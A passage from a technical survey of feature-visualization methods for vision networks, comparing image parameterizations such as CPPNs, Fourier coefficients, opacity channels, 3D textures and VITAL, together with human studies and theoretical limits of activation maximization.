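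Depth can also make training less stable. The eight-layer tanh generator in *the frog of cifar 10* drew curved, flowing surfaces but was prone to instability during training. A first layer of ReLUs, which set negative values to zero, was meant to add straighter, more rigid structure.

A CPPN is a function that a program can evaluate at any point, so its images have no fixed number of pixels. *A Diamond is Forever* (2016) explains that this makes very large images easy to produce. The 2018 notebook optimizes at 224 pixels and then draws the same network at 400 or 800.

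The larger drawing contains no extra evidence about the vision network, because the objective was computed only at 224 pixels and doesn't constrain the CPPN between those sample points. For example, a wave of 200 cycles sampled at 224 points looks exactly like a wave of 24 cycles. Drawn at 800 pixels, it becomes 200 fine stripes that had no part in the optimization. Shifting the sampling grid by a random fraction of a pixel at each step would discourage such hidden detail. A simpler check is to shrink the large drawing back to 224 pixels with proper smoothing and measure the activation again.

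### Evolved and trained CPPNs

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved smooth, regular CPPN images that an image classifier assigned to specific classes with high confidence, although people could not recognize the objects. An optimized image without speckle therefore may not resemble what normally activates the unit.

Recent research has examined whether the CPPN itself has an orderly structure. Each hidden neuron also assigns a number to every position, so a program can draw these numbers as an image. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) did this for Picbreeder networks, and Kumar and colleagues did the same to compare evolution with gradient descent.

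They rewrote an evolved CPPN that draws a skull as an equivalent layered network. They then trained a randomly initialized copy of this network to reproduce the skull's colour at every position until the two images looked the same. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons represented features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides of the skull did not match in any of the 12 hidden layers, and many neurons contained irregular fine patterns.

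Changing one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the mouth, while changing single weights in the trained copy distorted the skull without any recognizable meaning. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight sweeps to print, but they published the full set and considered the printed examples representative. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images, in ReLU networks and along random directions in weight space. People had selected the evolved networks over many generations for variations they liked, so the training method was not the only difference.

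Architecture also affects what gradient descent can learn. Gradient descent failed to reproduce the images on Picbreeder's original, irregular networks and succeeded only after the networks were converted to layered ones. According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), gradient descent can also find well-organized solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

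Other work from 2026 also treats CPPNs as models of learning rather than tools for visualizing a classifier. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) discusses the same contrast between evolved and trained versions of a Picbreeder butterfly. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses Picbreeder networks to study how networks lose old abilities while learning new ones.

A CPPN's hidden neurons may look like parts of a picture, but after gradient training they need not correspond to parts of the feature being visualized. The 2018 notebook animates between two CPPN images by averaging their weights and enlarging the result by up to 25% halfway through. The frames in between can be striking, but they are art rather than feature visualizations because nobody optimized them for any unit. *Interactive CPPNs in GLSL* (2018), which implements CPPNs as code for graphics cards, is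 also mainly artistic.

### Deep image prior

An untrained convolutional network can also generate the image. In *Deep Image Prior* (2017), Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky fed a fixed block of random numbers $z$ into such a network and optimized its weights $\theta$:

$$x=f_\theta(z)$$

"Deep Image Prior" uses this method mainly to repair photographs. Given a noisy photograph $x_0$, it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce $\lVert f_\theta(z)-x_0\rVert^2$. The network reproduces the shapes of the scene before it reproduces the noise, so stopping before the noise appears gives a cleaner picture. The network isn't trained on other photographs, so its preference for natural-looking structure comes from its architecture, which builds the image from coarse to fine and applies the same filters everywhere.

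In feature visualization, the activation of a unit replaces the squared error as the objective. The generator acts as another changing preconditioner, but it constrains the image much less than a small CPPN does. A CPPN computes each pixel from its coordinates alone, whereas a convolutional generator uses a neighbourhood of random values and so can place texture locally. Typical generators have more weights than the image has pixel values, so they can eventually reproduce noise. The result depends on when the run stops, as it does with scaled Fourier coefficients. The generator can also add checkerboards if its layers enlarge the image with overlapping windows.

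### Linking several images

A single image is of limited use for studying how two neurons interact. Researchers can instead optimize a series of images whose objective shifts gradually from one neuron to the other, for example with weights of 1 and 0 for the first image and 0.75 and 0.25 for the second. But each run places its patterns differently, so an eye may be at the top left of one image and the bottom right of the next. These accidental differences make it hard to see the changes caused by the shifting objective.

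*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* addresses this by giving all frames some variables in common. Frame $i$ is

$$P^i=\sigma\big(P^i_{\text{unique}}+P_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it sets the layout while each frame keeps its own detail. In the published code, six frames of 128 pixels have separate Fourier coefficients and common layers 64, 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide. Two further layers blend from one version to another across the series, which lets the layout drift gradually.

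The article illustrates the effect with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that each minimize

$$L(z)=(z^2-1)^2$$

The minima are at 1 and −1, so there are four joint solutions. The numbers are aligned in $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and have opposite signs in the other two. If the program optimizes them separately with small steps, each keeps the sign it started with, so with independent random starts they end up aligned half the time.

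To link them, let $x=s+u$ and $y=s+v$, with $s$ shared. Write $F(z)=4z(1-z^2)$ for the downhill direction of $L$. The variable $s$ receives the sum of both directions, so one step of plain gradient descent changes the two numbers by

$$\Delta x=\eta\,[2F(x)+F(y)],\qquad \Delta y=\eta\,[F(x)+2F(y)]$$

Starting from $x=0.3$ and $y=-0.1$, separate optimization ends at $(1,-1)$. With the shared variable and $\eta=0.05$, the stronger pull on $x$ also raises $y$. After three steps $y$ is just above zero, and the run ends at $(1,1)$. If $y$ starts at $-0.2$ instead, the pull is too weak and the run still ends at $(1,-1)$. All four solutions remain minima, but the aligned ones have larger basins.

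The basins grow because the average of $x$ and $y$ moves three times as fast as their difference under the same pull. Near zero, where both grow exponentially, the average increases a thousandfold in the time the difference takes to increase tenfold. The random start also helps, because $x$ and $y$ already have the same sign two thirds of the time if $s$, $u$ and $v$ are independent normal variables of equal variance.

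With six frames and one shared layer of equal strength, plain gradient ascent moves the common pattern seven times as fast as the differences between frames. Under Adam, the ratio is only about two when all the frames agree.

If the frames share every variable, they are identical whatever their objectives, and strong sharing produced nearly identical images in one of the article's experiments. Weaker sharing aligned the frames much better than separate runs did, but not perfectly. The objective for the published animation also rewarded similar activations in neighbouring frames, so its smooth transitions are not due to the shared variables alone.

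A smooth transition can also be misleading. A landmark may persist from frame to frame because the frames are linked, even if one of the neurons hardly responds to it. Comparing each linked frame's activation with that of an independently optimized image shows how much alignment reduces activation.

### Letting unimportant areas become transparent

An image for a single unit has to contain something everywhere, even in places that barely affect the unit. An extra opacity channel, usually called alpha, lets the optimizer make those places transparent. The opacity is optimized along with the rest of the image, whereas MACO derives its transparency map from gradients and leaves the optimization unchanged.

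A vision network accepts only red, green and blue, so the program first places the image $I$ over a background $B$:

$$O=I\,\alpha+B\,(1-\alpha)$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 is opaque and 0 is fully transparent. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* also corrects for the nonlinear way image files store brightness.

If the background is always black, a transparent pixel gives the network the same input as an opaque black one. For example, a unit may respond to the dark pupil of an eye, so that darkening one pupil pixel strongly raises its activation. Making that pixel opaque rather than transparent doesn't raise the activation further, so the pupil can become as transparent as pixels that don't affect the unit.

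The remedy is a new random background at every step. Averaged over many steps, a transparent pupil pixel is now grey, and opaque black clearly activates the unit more. Variation also matters where the unit prefers exactly that average grey. If the activation falls by $\lambda(O-O^{*})^2$ when a pixel differs from its ideal value $O^{*}$, and the background has variance $\sigma_B^2$, transparency costs an average of

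$$\lambda(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_B^2$$

even when the mean colour is ideal. Where the unit is insensitive, $\lambda$ is near zero and transparency is nearly free.

Mordvintsev and colleagues tried real photographs and several kinds of noise as backgrounds. The choice made little difference as long as the backgrounds were random enough, so they used smooth Gaussian noise. They also tried backgrounds optimized to lower the activation, but these worked no better and seemed to make the area around an object opaque, shielding it from the background.

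Random backgrounds alone do not create much transparency, because a fully opaque image gives the optimizer complete control. The article therefore multiplies the objective by one minus the mean opacity $\bar\alpha$:

$$f_{\text{new}}=f_{\text{old}}\,(1-\bar\alpha)$$

For an image of $N$ pixels, raising the opacity of pixel $p$ is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{old}}}{\partial\alpha_p}>\frac{f_{\text{old}}}{N(1-\bar\alpha)}$$

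The pressure towards transparency grows as the image becomes more opaque. A pixel has to add 1.3 times the average activation per pixel when the mean opacity is 25%, and ten times that average when it is 90%.

Under this formula, the size of the opaque area is a poor measure of the size of a feature. If every pixel contributes equally and the activation is proportional to the opaque area, the objective is proportional to $\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)$, which is largest at 50% opacity. Half of the image then becomes transparent although all of it matters equally. Adding a constant to the activation also changes how much of the image becomes transparent. If the activation is negative, as it can be at the start of a run, the formula rewards opacity, because multiplying a negative number by a factor closer to zero increases it.

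Transparency is most useful for single units and class outputs, because with a channel objective nearly every region matters to some unit. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that arranges small visualizations of many activation patterns on a grid, has an opacity option with random backgrounds but turns it off when drawing the atlas. Its code also lacks the factor $1-\bar\alpha$, so turning the option on would not reproduce the method described here.

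### Optimizing the texture of a 3D object

A 3D model usually consists of a mesh of triangles and a flat image, called the texture, that supplies its colours. A UV map gives every corner of every triangle a position in the texture. The map has to cut a closed surface into patches, so neighbouring points on the object can lie far apart in the texture.

Optimizing the flat texture as an ordinary picture ignores these cuts, so patterns break off at the edges of patches and leave visible seams on the object. The patterns also vary in direction and size across the surface. Their size varies because the map may give triangles of the same size very different numbers of texture pixels.

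*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* optimizes the texture through views of the finished object:

1. Start with a random texture built from scaled Fourier coefficients.
2. Place the camera at a random position, aimed at the centre of the object.
3. Render the object, recording the texture position that supplies the colour of each screen pixel.
4. Run the vision network on the rendered view and compute the gradient for the screen pixels.
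5. Send each pixel's gradient back to its texture position, and from there to the Fourier coefficients.
6. Update the coefficients and choose a new view.

For a fixed view $v$, rendering in this way is linear, $x=A_vT$, where $T$ is the texture, so the gradient for the texture is $A_v^{\top}g$. A screen pixel rarely falls exactly on one texture pixel, so its colour is a weighted average of the four nearest. If it lies a quarter of the way from the left pair to the right pair and halfway down, the two left pixels receive 37.5% of its gradient each, and the two right pixels 12.5% each.

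Seams fade because the two sides of a cut appear next to each other on the screen. The vision network's input therefore includes any break in the pattern, and the gradient can correct both sides even though they are stored far apart. Scale and direction also become consistent because the objective depends on how a pattern appears in the view, so a stretched patch receives a pattern that is compressed in the texture.

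The method gives no direct gradient to deep folds and other surfaces that no camera sees, and unused parts of the texture keep their random starting noise. Optimizing the view from one side can also undo changes that helped the view from the other. The Fourier scale favours smoothness in the flat texture, where neighbouring patches may belong to unrelated parts of the object, so it does not directly smooth colours across the seams. The method changes only the colours, so it cannot show what shape would activate a unit most strongly.

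Athalye and colleagues had already used random views of a 3D model to make physical objects that fool a classifier. The 2018 article uses them mostly for art. It applies the style of a painting to models such as the Stanford Bunny, a standard test object, and takes the content from the original texture. At first every view tended to pick up every element of the style, so stars from *The Starry Night* appeared on all sides. The researchers reduced this by comparing the painting with a running average of the style over recent views. In the published code, each new view contributes 5% to that average.

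### Painting with brushstrokes

Feature visualization can also optimize a set of brushstrokes. *Neural Painters* (2019) trained a network to imitate a painting program, given the position, colour, size and pressure of each stroke. Because the network is differentiable, gradient ascent could adjust the strokes to activate a classifier's output for an ImageNet class such as panda. Optimizing for several classifiers at once improved the pictures.

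The experiments also exposed a problem that can affect any parameterization with on–off variables. One version had a variable for lifting the brush off the canvas. When it was trained to copy given images, the strokes soon became invisible. Small changes to any variable left them invisible, so the gradient was zero and training stopped. Removing the discrete variables fixed the problem.

The pictures change with the number of strokes, the imitation of the painting program and the classifier. They are best treated as art, since a black and white smear that a classifier labels a panda may get its shape as much from the brush as from the network.

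## Choosing a parameterization and testing what it shows

The best parameterization depends on what the image is for, and each one tends to fail in its own way.

| Parameterization | Main use | What it suppresses | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Baseline for comparison | Nothing | Almost none | Speckle and checkerboards |
| Pixels with penalties or blurring | Simple programs | Fine detail, including real edges | Penalty weights to tune | Soft or washed-out images |
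| Scaled Fourier coefficients | General default | Early growth of fine detail | One extra transform in each direction per step | Fine detail returns in long runs and on some recent networks |
| Decorrelated colour | Addition to most other methods | Early growth of colour noise | One 3×3 matrix | Real colour preferences appear late |
| Stacked resolutions | Short runs, edits to photographs | Early growth of fine detail | Up to 75 times as many variables | Features that depend on fine texture are lost |
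| Enlargement in stages | A single coherent layout | Fine detail in the early stages | Long runs | Speckle in the last stage |
| MACO | Class outputs of deep networks | Any excess over the average spectrum | A stored spectrum and random crops | Regular textures are impossible, and irrelevant waves look important |
| CPPN | Smooth images of any size, art | Most fine and local detail | Weights that each affect the whole image | The CPPN's own style dominates |
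| Untrained generator | Locally varied texture | Early growth of noise | A second large network | Late noise, checkerboards |
| Shared variables | Comparing related units | Accidental differences in layout | Several images per run | Shared landmarks that one unit ignores |
| Opacity channel | Finding the areas that matter | Unimportant background | Random backgrounds, an extra term in the objective | The opaque area misstates a feature's size |
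| Texture of a 3D object | Patterns on surfaces | Seams, patterns that work from one view only | Rendering at every step | Starting noise stays on hidden surfaces |

Scaled Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours are a sensible first choice for most units, provided that the code scales the coefficients by frequency. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits optimization in the frequency domain with suppressing high-frequency noise, but its formula is an inverse Fourier transform without this scaling. Under plain gradient ascent, that formula produces the same images as optimizing pixels directly.

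Settings that work on one network can fail on another. *SpiderNets* (2025) trained vision networks to predict how much fear a picture of a spider causes, then used Lucent to optimize images for the highest predicted fear. It ran Adam for 512 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, with Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours. These settings produced usable images on a ResNet, but on ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, they produced iridescent, high-frequency patterns that were barely interpretable. The paper reports these as negative results. It did not retune the settings for ConvNeXtV2, so the failure does not show that the parameterization is unsuitable for that network.

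Pixel optimization with penalties also remains in use. *SALVE* maximizes the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature minus penalties on large pixel values and total variation. At each step, it pads the image by 16 grey pixels, shifts it by up to 8, rescales and rotates it, and crops it to 224 pixels. In one run on a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ten classes, the image changed from noise to round shapes and then to the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

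A rough image may be good enough when other tests also provide evidence of what a feature means. A saliency map located the golf-ball feature in a photograph, and in another experiment, weakening the classifier weights linked to a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero while hardly affecting other classes.

### A fair comparison

Many published comparisons change several things at once. Lucid's style-transfer notebook changed the frequency scale and the colours together, and MACO's benchmark gave each method different augmentations. A fairer procedure has seven steps:

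1. Choose the units at random before making any images.
2. Use the same network, objective, augmentations and random seeds for every parameterization. Convert one starting image into each set of variables where possible. (MACO needs its own start because its magnitudes are fixed.)
3. Tune the learning rate separately for each parameterization, on units that play no further part in the comparison and with the same number of trials for each.
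4. Measure the activation of each finished image without augmentations, and divide it by the highest activation the unit reaches on a large set of photographs.
5. Plot the average power spectrum of the finished images beside that of photographs.
6. Repeat some runs with 10 to 20 times as many steps and plot the spectrum again.
7. Publish the images for every unit or for a random selection, and hide the method from anyone who judges them.

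The learning rate should be tuned separately for each parameterization because the same rate changes the image by different amounts in each. The rule for choosing the best rate should be fixed in advance and should not depend on how the images look, since choosing by appearance would favour whichever method receives the most attention. One suitable rule is to choose the rate that gives the highest average activation after a set number of steps.

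If the ratio in step 4 is well below 1, the run has failed, because ordinary photographs activate the unit more strongly than the optimized image does. Either the optimizer did badly or the parameterization excludes what the unit responds to. A ratio far above 1 shows that the optimizer succeeded, but also that the image drives the unit beyond its ordinary range.

The long runs help to distinguish a delay in fine detail from a lasting change.

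### An illustrative design

To measure how much the frequency scale and the colour matrix each contribute on a model such as ResNet-50, a researcher needs to test all four combinations of pixels or scaled Fourier coefficients with ordinary or decorrelated colours. The researcher can add MACO with decorrelated colours as a fifth version.

The researcher picks 40 channels at random, ten from each of four layers, and makes five images per channel with each version, which takes 1,000 runs of 512 steps. To tune each version, the researcher tries seven learning rates on eight other channels, which adds 280 runs. One longer run of 10,240 steps for each channel and version brings the total to about 2.7 million steps, which would take 15 hours at 50 steps per second.

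The results below are invented to show how to read such an experiment. "Fine energy" is the share of contrast energy in waves with periods under four pixels.

| Version | Activation ÷ highest on photographs | Fine energy, 512 steps | Fine energy, 10,240 steps | Colour's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, ordinary colour | 5.0 | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| Pixels, decorrelated colour | 4.8 | 68% | 74% | 14% |
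| Fourier, ordinary colour | 3.5 | 18% | 45% | 62% |
| Fourier, decorrelated colour | 3.4 | 17% | 44% | 12% |
| MACO, decorrelated colour | 2.6 | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| Photographs | 1 | 15% | – | 9% |

With these numbers, the frequency scale would account for almost all of the reduction in fine detail, and the colour matrix for almost all of the reduction in colour noise. The rise from 17% to 44% would mean that the smoothness of the Fourier images depended partly on stopping after 512 steps. MACO's constant 15% would not be evidence about the network, because the method fixes it in advance.

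The five images for a channel are not independent evidence, so the researcher should average their activations before comparing versions across the 40 channels. Suppose the logarithm of the activation ratio between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.5 across channels. The standard error of its mean is then $0.5/\sqrt{40}\approx0.08$, and a 95% confidence interval would exclude zero only if the average activations differed by about 17% or more.

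### Matching photographs instead of maximizing activation

Another way to get natural-looking images is to change the objective. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image so that its activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs. The references are 50 random training photographs of the class when visualizing a class, and the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph, when visualizing a hidden unit.

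For each channel in several layers, the program sorts the activations of every reference photograph and averages them rank by rank. It then matches the largest activation of the new image to the largest average, the second largest to the second, and so on. If $z_i$ is an activation of the new image and $z_i^{r}$ is its match, the loss for $n$ activations is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-z_i^{r})^2$$

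Suppose a channel has activations 6, 1, 5 and 4 at four positions, while the sorted average for the reference photographs is 4, 1, 0, 0. The matched values are 4, 0, 1 and 0, and the loss is 9.25. Activation maximization would push all four activations up, but the matching loss pulls them all down, most strongly at the last two positions, where the pattern is an unwanted copy. The matching loss therefore discourages repetition unless the photographs also contain it.

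Photographs that activate a beak detector often also contain grass, so matching alone would reproduce the grass. For hidden units, the researchers therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of its contribution to the target unit. They also add small penalties on total variation and the magnitude of pixel values. The program apparently optimizes pixels directly, so it can avoid much of the usual noise without a Fourier parameterization.

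The researchers compared the methods on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with three images per class. Each cell in the table lists the results for VITAL, MACO and Fourier, in that order. Accuracy is the share of images that the visualized network assigns to the right class. FID uses ResNet50's activations, and lower is better. The last two columns give the share that CLIP assigns to the right class, first for the optimized images and then for real photographs.

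| Network | Accuracy | FID | CLIP | CLIP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.9% / 29.4% / 21.3% | 59 / 361 / 422 | 66.6% / 12.9% / 6.7% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 100% / 66.1% / 60.1% | 89 / 370 / 454 | 63.5% / 7.2% / 2.8% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9% / 9.2% / 15.5% | 79 / 419 / 410 | 58.7% / 9.3% / 4.9% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.8% / 44.3% / 25.3% | 128 / 372 / 448 | 68.2% / 3.9% / 1.7% | 64.8% |
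| ViT-L-32 | 89.6% / 24.9% / 17.0% | 174 / 281 / 332 | 56.0% / 17.5% / 10.3% | 65.8% |

VITAL leads by a wide margin on every score. The CLIP result is the strongest evidence, because CLIP was not used in the optimization. FID favours methods that match activation statistics, as VITAL does, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this. DeepInversion, an older method that also matches these statistics, had a better FID than VITAL on ResNet50 (36 against 59), but CLIP recognized only 30% of its images. A VITAL class image took about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO.

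The MACO and Fourier scores are suspiciously low. Both methods maximized the class logit, yet ResNet50 assigned most of their images to other classes. The researchers also compared optimized images for 90 hidden units of ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. On average, an optimized image activated its unit more strongly than such a photograph 56% of the time with VITAL, 31% with Fourier and 26% with MACO. Methods that maximize activation should normally beat photographs on this measure, so the Fourier and MACO runs would have failed step 4 of the procedure above.

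The settings may be part of the reason. The Fourier runs used MACO's augmentations and its learning rate of 1.0, which is 20 times the rate in the 2017 recipe. With Lucid's constants, Adam would change the coarsest wave by 0.5 per step, enough to saturate large areas quickly. The shared augmentations provide a comparison missing from the MACO paper, and MACO was more accurate than Fourier on four of the five networks, but using the same learning rate for both methods does not make the comparison fair.

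The researchers also found highly repetitive patterns in both the MACO and the Fourier images. They attribute the repetition to activation maximization, because every extra copy of a pattern increases the activation. The random crops could have the same effect. Each crop covers only a fraction of the canvas, so the optimizer has to make every part of the image activate the class by itself. The whole image then becomes a collage of small copies, which the network may not recognize. Repeating the runs with crops that cover most of the canvas would test this explanation.

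In a user study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name or a set of reference photographs, and VITAL received far more high scores than the other methods. Participants also described images in their own words, and a language model compared each description with the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion. The descriptions are better evidence than the ratings because participants had no label or photographs to guide them, and because rating images against photographs favours a method that uses photographs as its target.

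### What the reference photographs cost

The references make it harder to tell what the network contributed. Görgün and colleagues kept the network and target the same but added 5, 10 or 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set. CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3% respectively, while the network's own accuracy stayed above 99.8%. The image therefore depends strongly on the chosen photographs.

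A method that imitates training photographs, such as VITAL, also cannot reveal that a class logit responds strongly to a pattern none of them contains. Activation maximization may find such a pattern. Reference photographs also bring back features that merely accompany an activation, which optimized images were meant to separate out. Relevance scores help, but the class images in the main comparison do not use them. Adding them for the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, left only the cap and spore colour prominent.

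Sorting also discards positions, so the loss does not directly specify where the parts of an object belong. This may explain why VITAL struggled with complex scenes such as an ambulance and produced unrealistic structure in a Persian cat. A useful control would run the method with the same reference photographs on a network with random weights. Anything recognizable in those images would come from the photographs and the architecture, not from training.

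### Do Fourier images help people predict activations?

Legible images are only useful if they help people understand the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using images made by the 2017 method for channels of InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet). Participants saw either optimized images or photographs, nine with high activations for a channel and nine with low ones. They used these as a guide to judge which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly and which activated it very little.

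Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task harder. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, one with a 90-pixel square placed where it reduced the channel's activation most and the other with the square where it reduced activation least. They chose the copy that still activated the channel strongly. The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed 50 in each of five groups, which saw optimized images, photographs, a mixture of the two, partly blurred photographs or no examples.

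| Task | Optimized images | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 10 participants | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Same task, second experiment with 23 participants | 72% | 91% | Not given |
| Same task, one strongly activating example only | 65% | 73% | Not given |
| Choose between two covered copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row. The optimized images clearly helped in the first task, but photographs helped more. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than non-experts, and channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier.

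Photographs have an advantage when the test questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the test is appropriate because people mostly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. This is reasonable for that purpose, but not when the aim is to find inputs the network handles badly or to separate features that always occur together in photographs.

The covered-copy task is a more direct test of that last purpose, and optimized images gave no advantage over photographs there either. Simple rules did almost as well: choosing the copy with the main object less covered, or the one whose square hid the less varied area, gave 63% accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy differed greatly between channels and tended to rise when the effects of the two squares differed more. A square of fixed size tests a small feature only crudely, so the task may underestimate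 what people learned from the images.

Two later studies used versions of the same task. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* tested class logits and found a benefit from MACO but no significant benefit from Fourier images. Görgün and colleagues tested nine hidden units of ResNet50 with 42 participants, who were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, so VITAL and Fourier would differ by only ten answers. The study reported no group without visualizations, so the high scores could partly reflect easy questions.

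None of these studies compared Fourier images with images optimized as pixels, so they measure how useful the complete 2017 method is to people, but not whether its parameterization makes it more useful. Zimmermann and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of example, so other researchers could test pixel images on a new group without repeating the original experiment.

### Does removing fine detail remove part of the answer?

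The main objection to smoother parameterizations is that they may discard patterns the network uses. An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers keep changes to the method that make the images more intelligible. Intelligible images are then weak evidence about whether the network itself is intelligible, because the method was selected to produce them. The essay compares this to trying many statistical analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result.

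The usual reply is that strong, regular high-frequency patterns almost never occur in photographs, so they have little to do with the network's ordinary behaviour. According to the essay, this may be true but is unproven. Borowski and colleagues also note that adversarial examples suggest networks may rely on features people cannot see.

The reply is plausible for the strong speckle in a typical pixel image. But fine detail makes up about 15% of the contrast energy in photographs on a 224-pixel canvas, and a unit could respond to a faint version of the speckle. The gradient measurements by Muzellec, Fel and colleagues support the reply, but they are averages for class outputs, and a particular hidden channel could be an exception.

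How serious the objection is also depends on the parameterization. With scaled Fourier coefficients, fine detail only appears later, so a longer run can reveal it. The coarse 64×64 grid that Bladon and Bent used excludes fine detail however long the run lasts, so their greyscale images cannot show whether a brain region's predicted response depends on it.

Two tests can settle the matter for an individual unit:

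- Remove all waves with periods under four pixels from several thousand photographs, and compare the ranking of the unit's activations before and after. As a control, remove the same amount of energy from coarser waves. If the ranking barely changes when the fine waves are gone, the unit makes little use of them in photographs.
- Extract the fine detail from a pixel-optimized image, weaken it to the contrast that fine detail has in photographs, and add it to ordinary photographs. As a control, add detail with the same magnitudes but random phases. If the optimized detail raises the activation much more, the unit is sensitive to that pattern even at natural strength.

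The second test can show that a unit is sensitive to a pattern, but not how often that pattern occurs in photographs. If a unit fails the first test, a smooth visualization leaves out something that matters in ordinary use, so the pixel image is worth showing beside it.

### How networks process photographs and optimized images

A network could process a photograph and an optimized image differently yet produce the same output. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in InceptionV1, using images made for its class outputs with the 2017 method. Class outputs are convenient targets because we know what they are supposed to detect.

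For each layer, they measured how similarly the network responds to two images, using the rank correlation between the activations they produce. They rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two photographs of different classes scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, an optimized image and a photograph of the same class scored close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat was about as similar to images optimized for "cat" as to photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

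Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Low scores in the early layers are weak evidence for this, because those layers respond to colours and textures, and an image could show the right object in unnatural colours. Low scores in the middle layers are stronger evidence, since researchers describe those layers as detecting parts of objects. But the correlation includes every activation in a layer, even those that hardly influence the class output. The result counts against using a class image to infer the intermediate steps, but it does not show that the image misrepresents what the class output responds to.

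The check used only one parameterization, so adding it to the comparison above would be useful. MACO or stacked resolutions might score higher than the 2017 method in the middle layers. A high score would be less informative for VITAL, because VITAL directly matches activation statistics at several layers. The researchers regard the check as necessary but not sufficient, so passing it would not prove that an image is reliable.

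### What a maximum reveals about a function

Even a perfect optimizer could find only the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone who knows those two inputs and their activations could predict the unit's activation $f(x)$ for any other image. Without looking at the inputs at all, one can always guess the midpoint between the two activations, and the error is then at most

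$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

They proved that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if we know that training produced the network. The same holds for monotonic functions and for functions made of flat pieces. Also, no method is guaranteed to tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A function of one variable shows why. Suppose $f$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$. It might stay near 0 until just before the end, or jump almost to 1 at the start and then level off. The two functions have the same lowest and highest points, but at $x=0.5$ one is close to 0 and the other close to 1. Guarantees require much stronger knowledge, for example that the function is a straight line in one variable. If we know that the activation can change only slowly with the image, we can at least tell which extreme is closer.

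These theorems apply to every parameterization because they assume that the search for the extremes has succeeded. But they concern the worst case, and real units may behave better. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants used optimized images to predict which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. They were right 82% of the time, although the photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range. The theorems also do not cover methods such as VITAL that are designed to find something other than a maximum.

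Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other evidence such as photographs. Suppose several optimized images suggest that a channel detects dog snouts. A researcher could write down that hypothesis, collect 100 new photographs of dogs, and measure the channel's activation with the snout covered and with an equal area of the body covered. If covering the snout does not reduce the activation more than covering the body does, the hypothesis is wrong.
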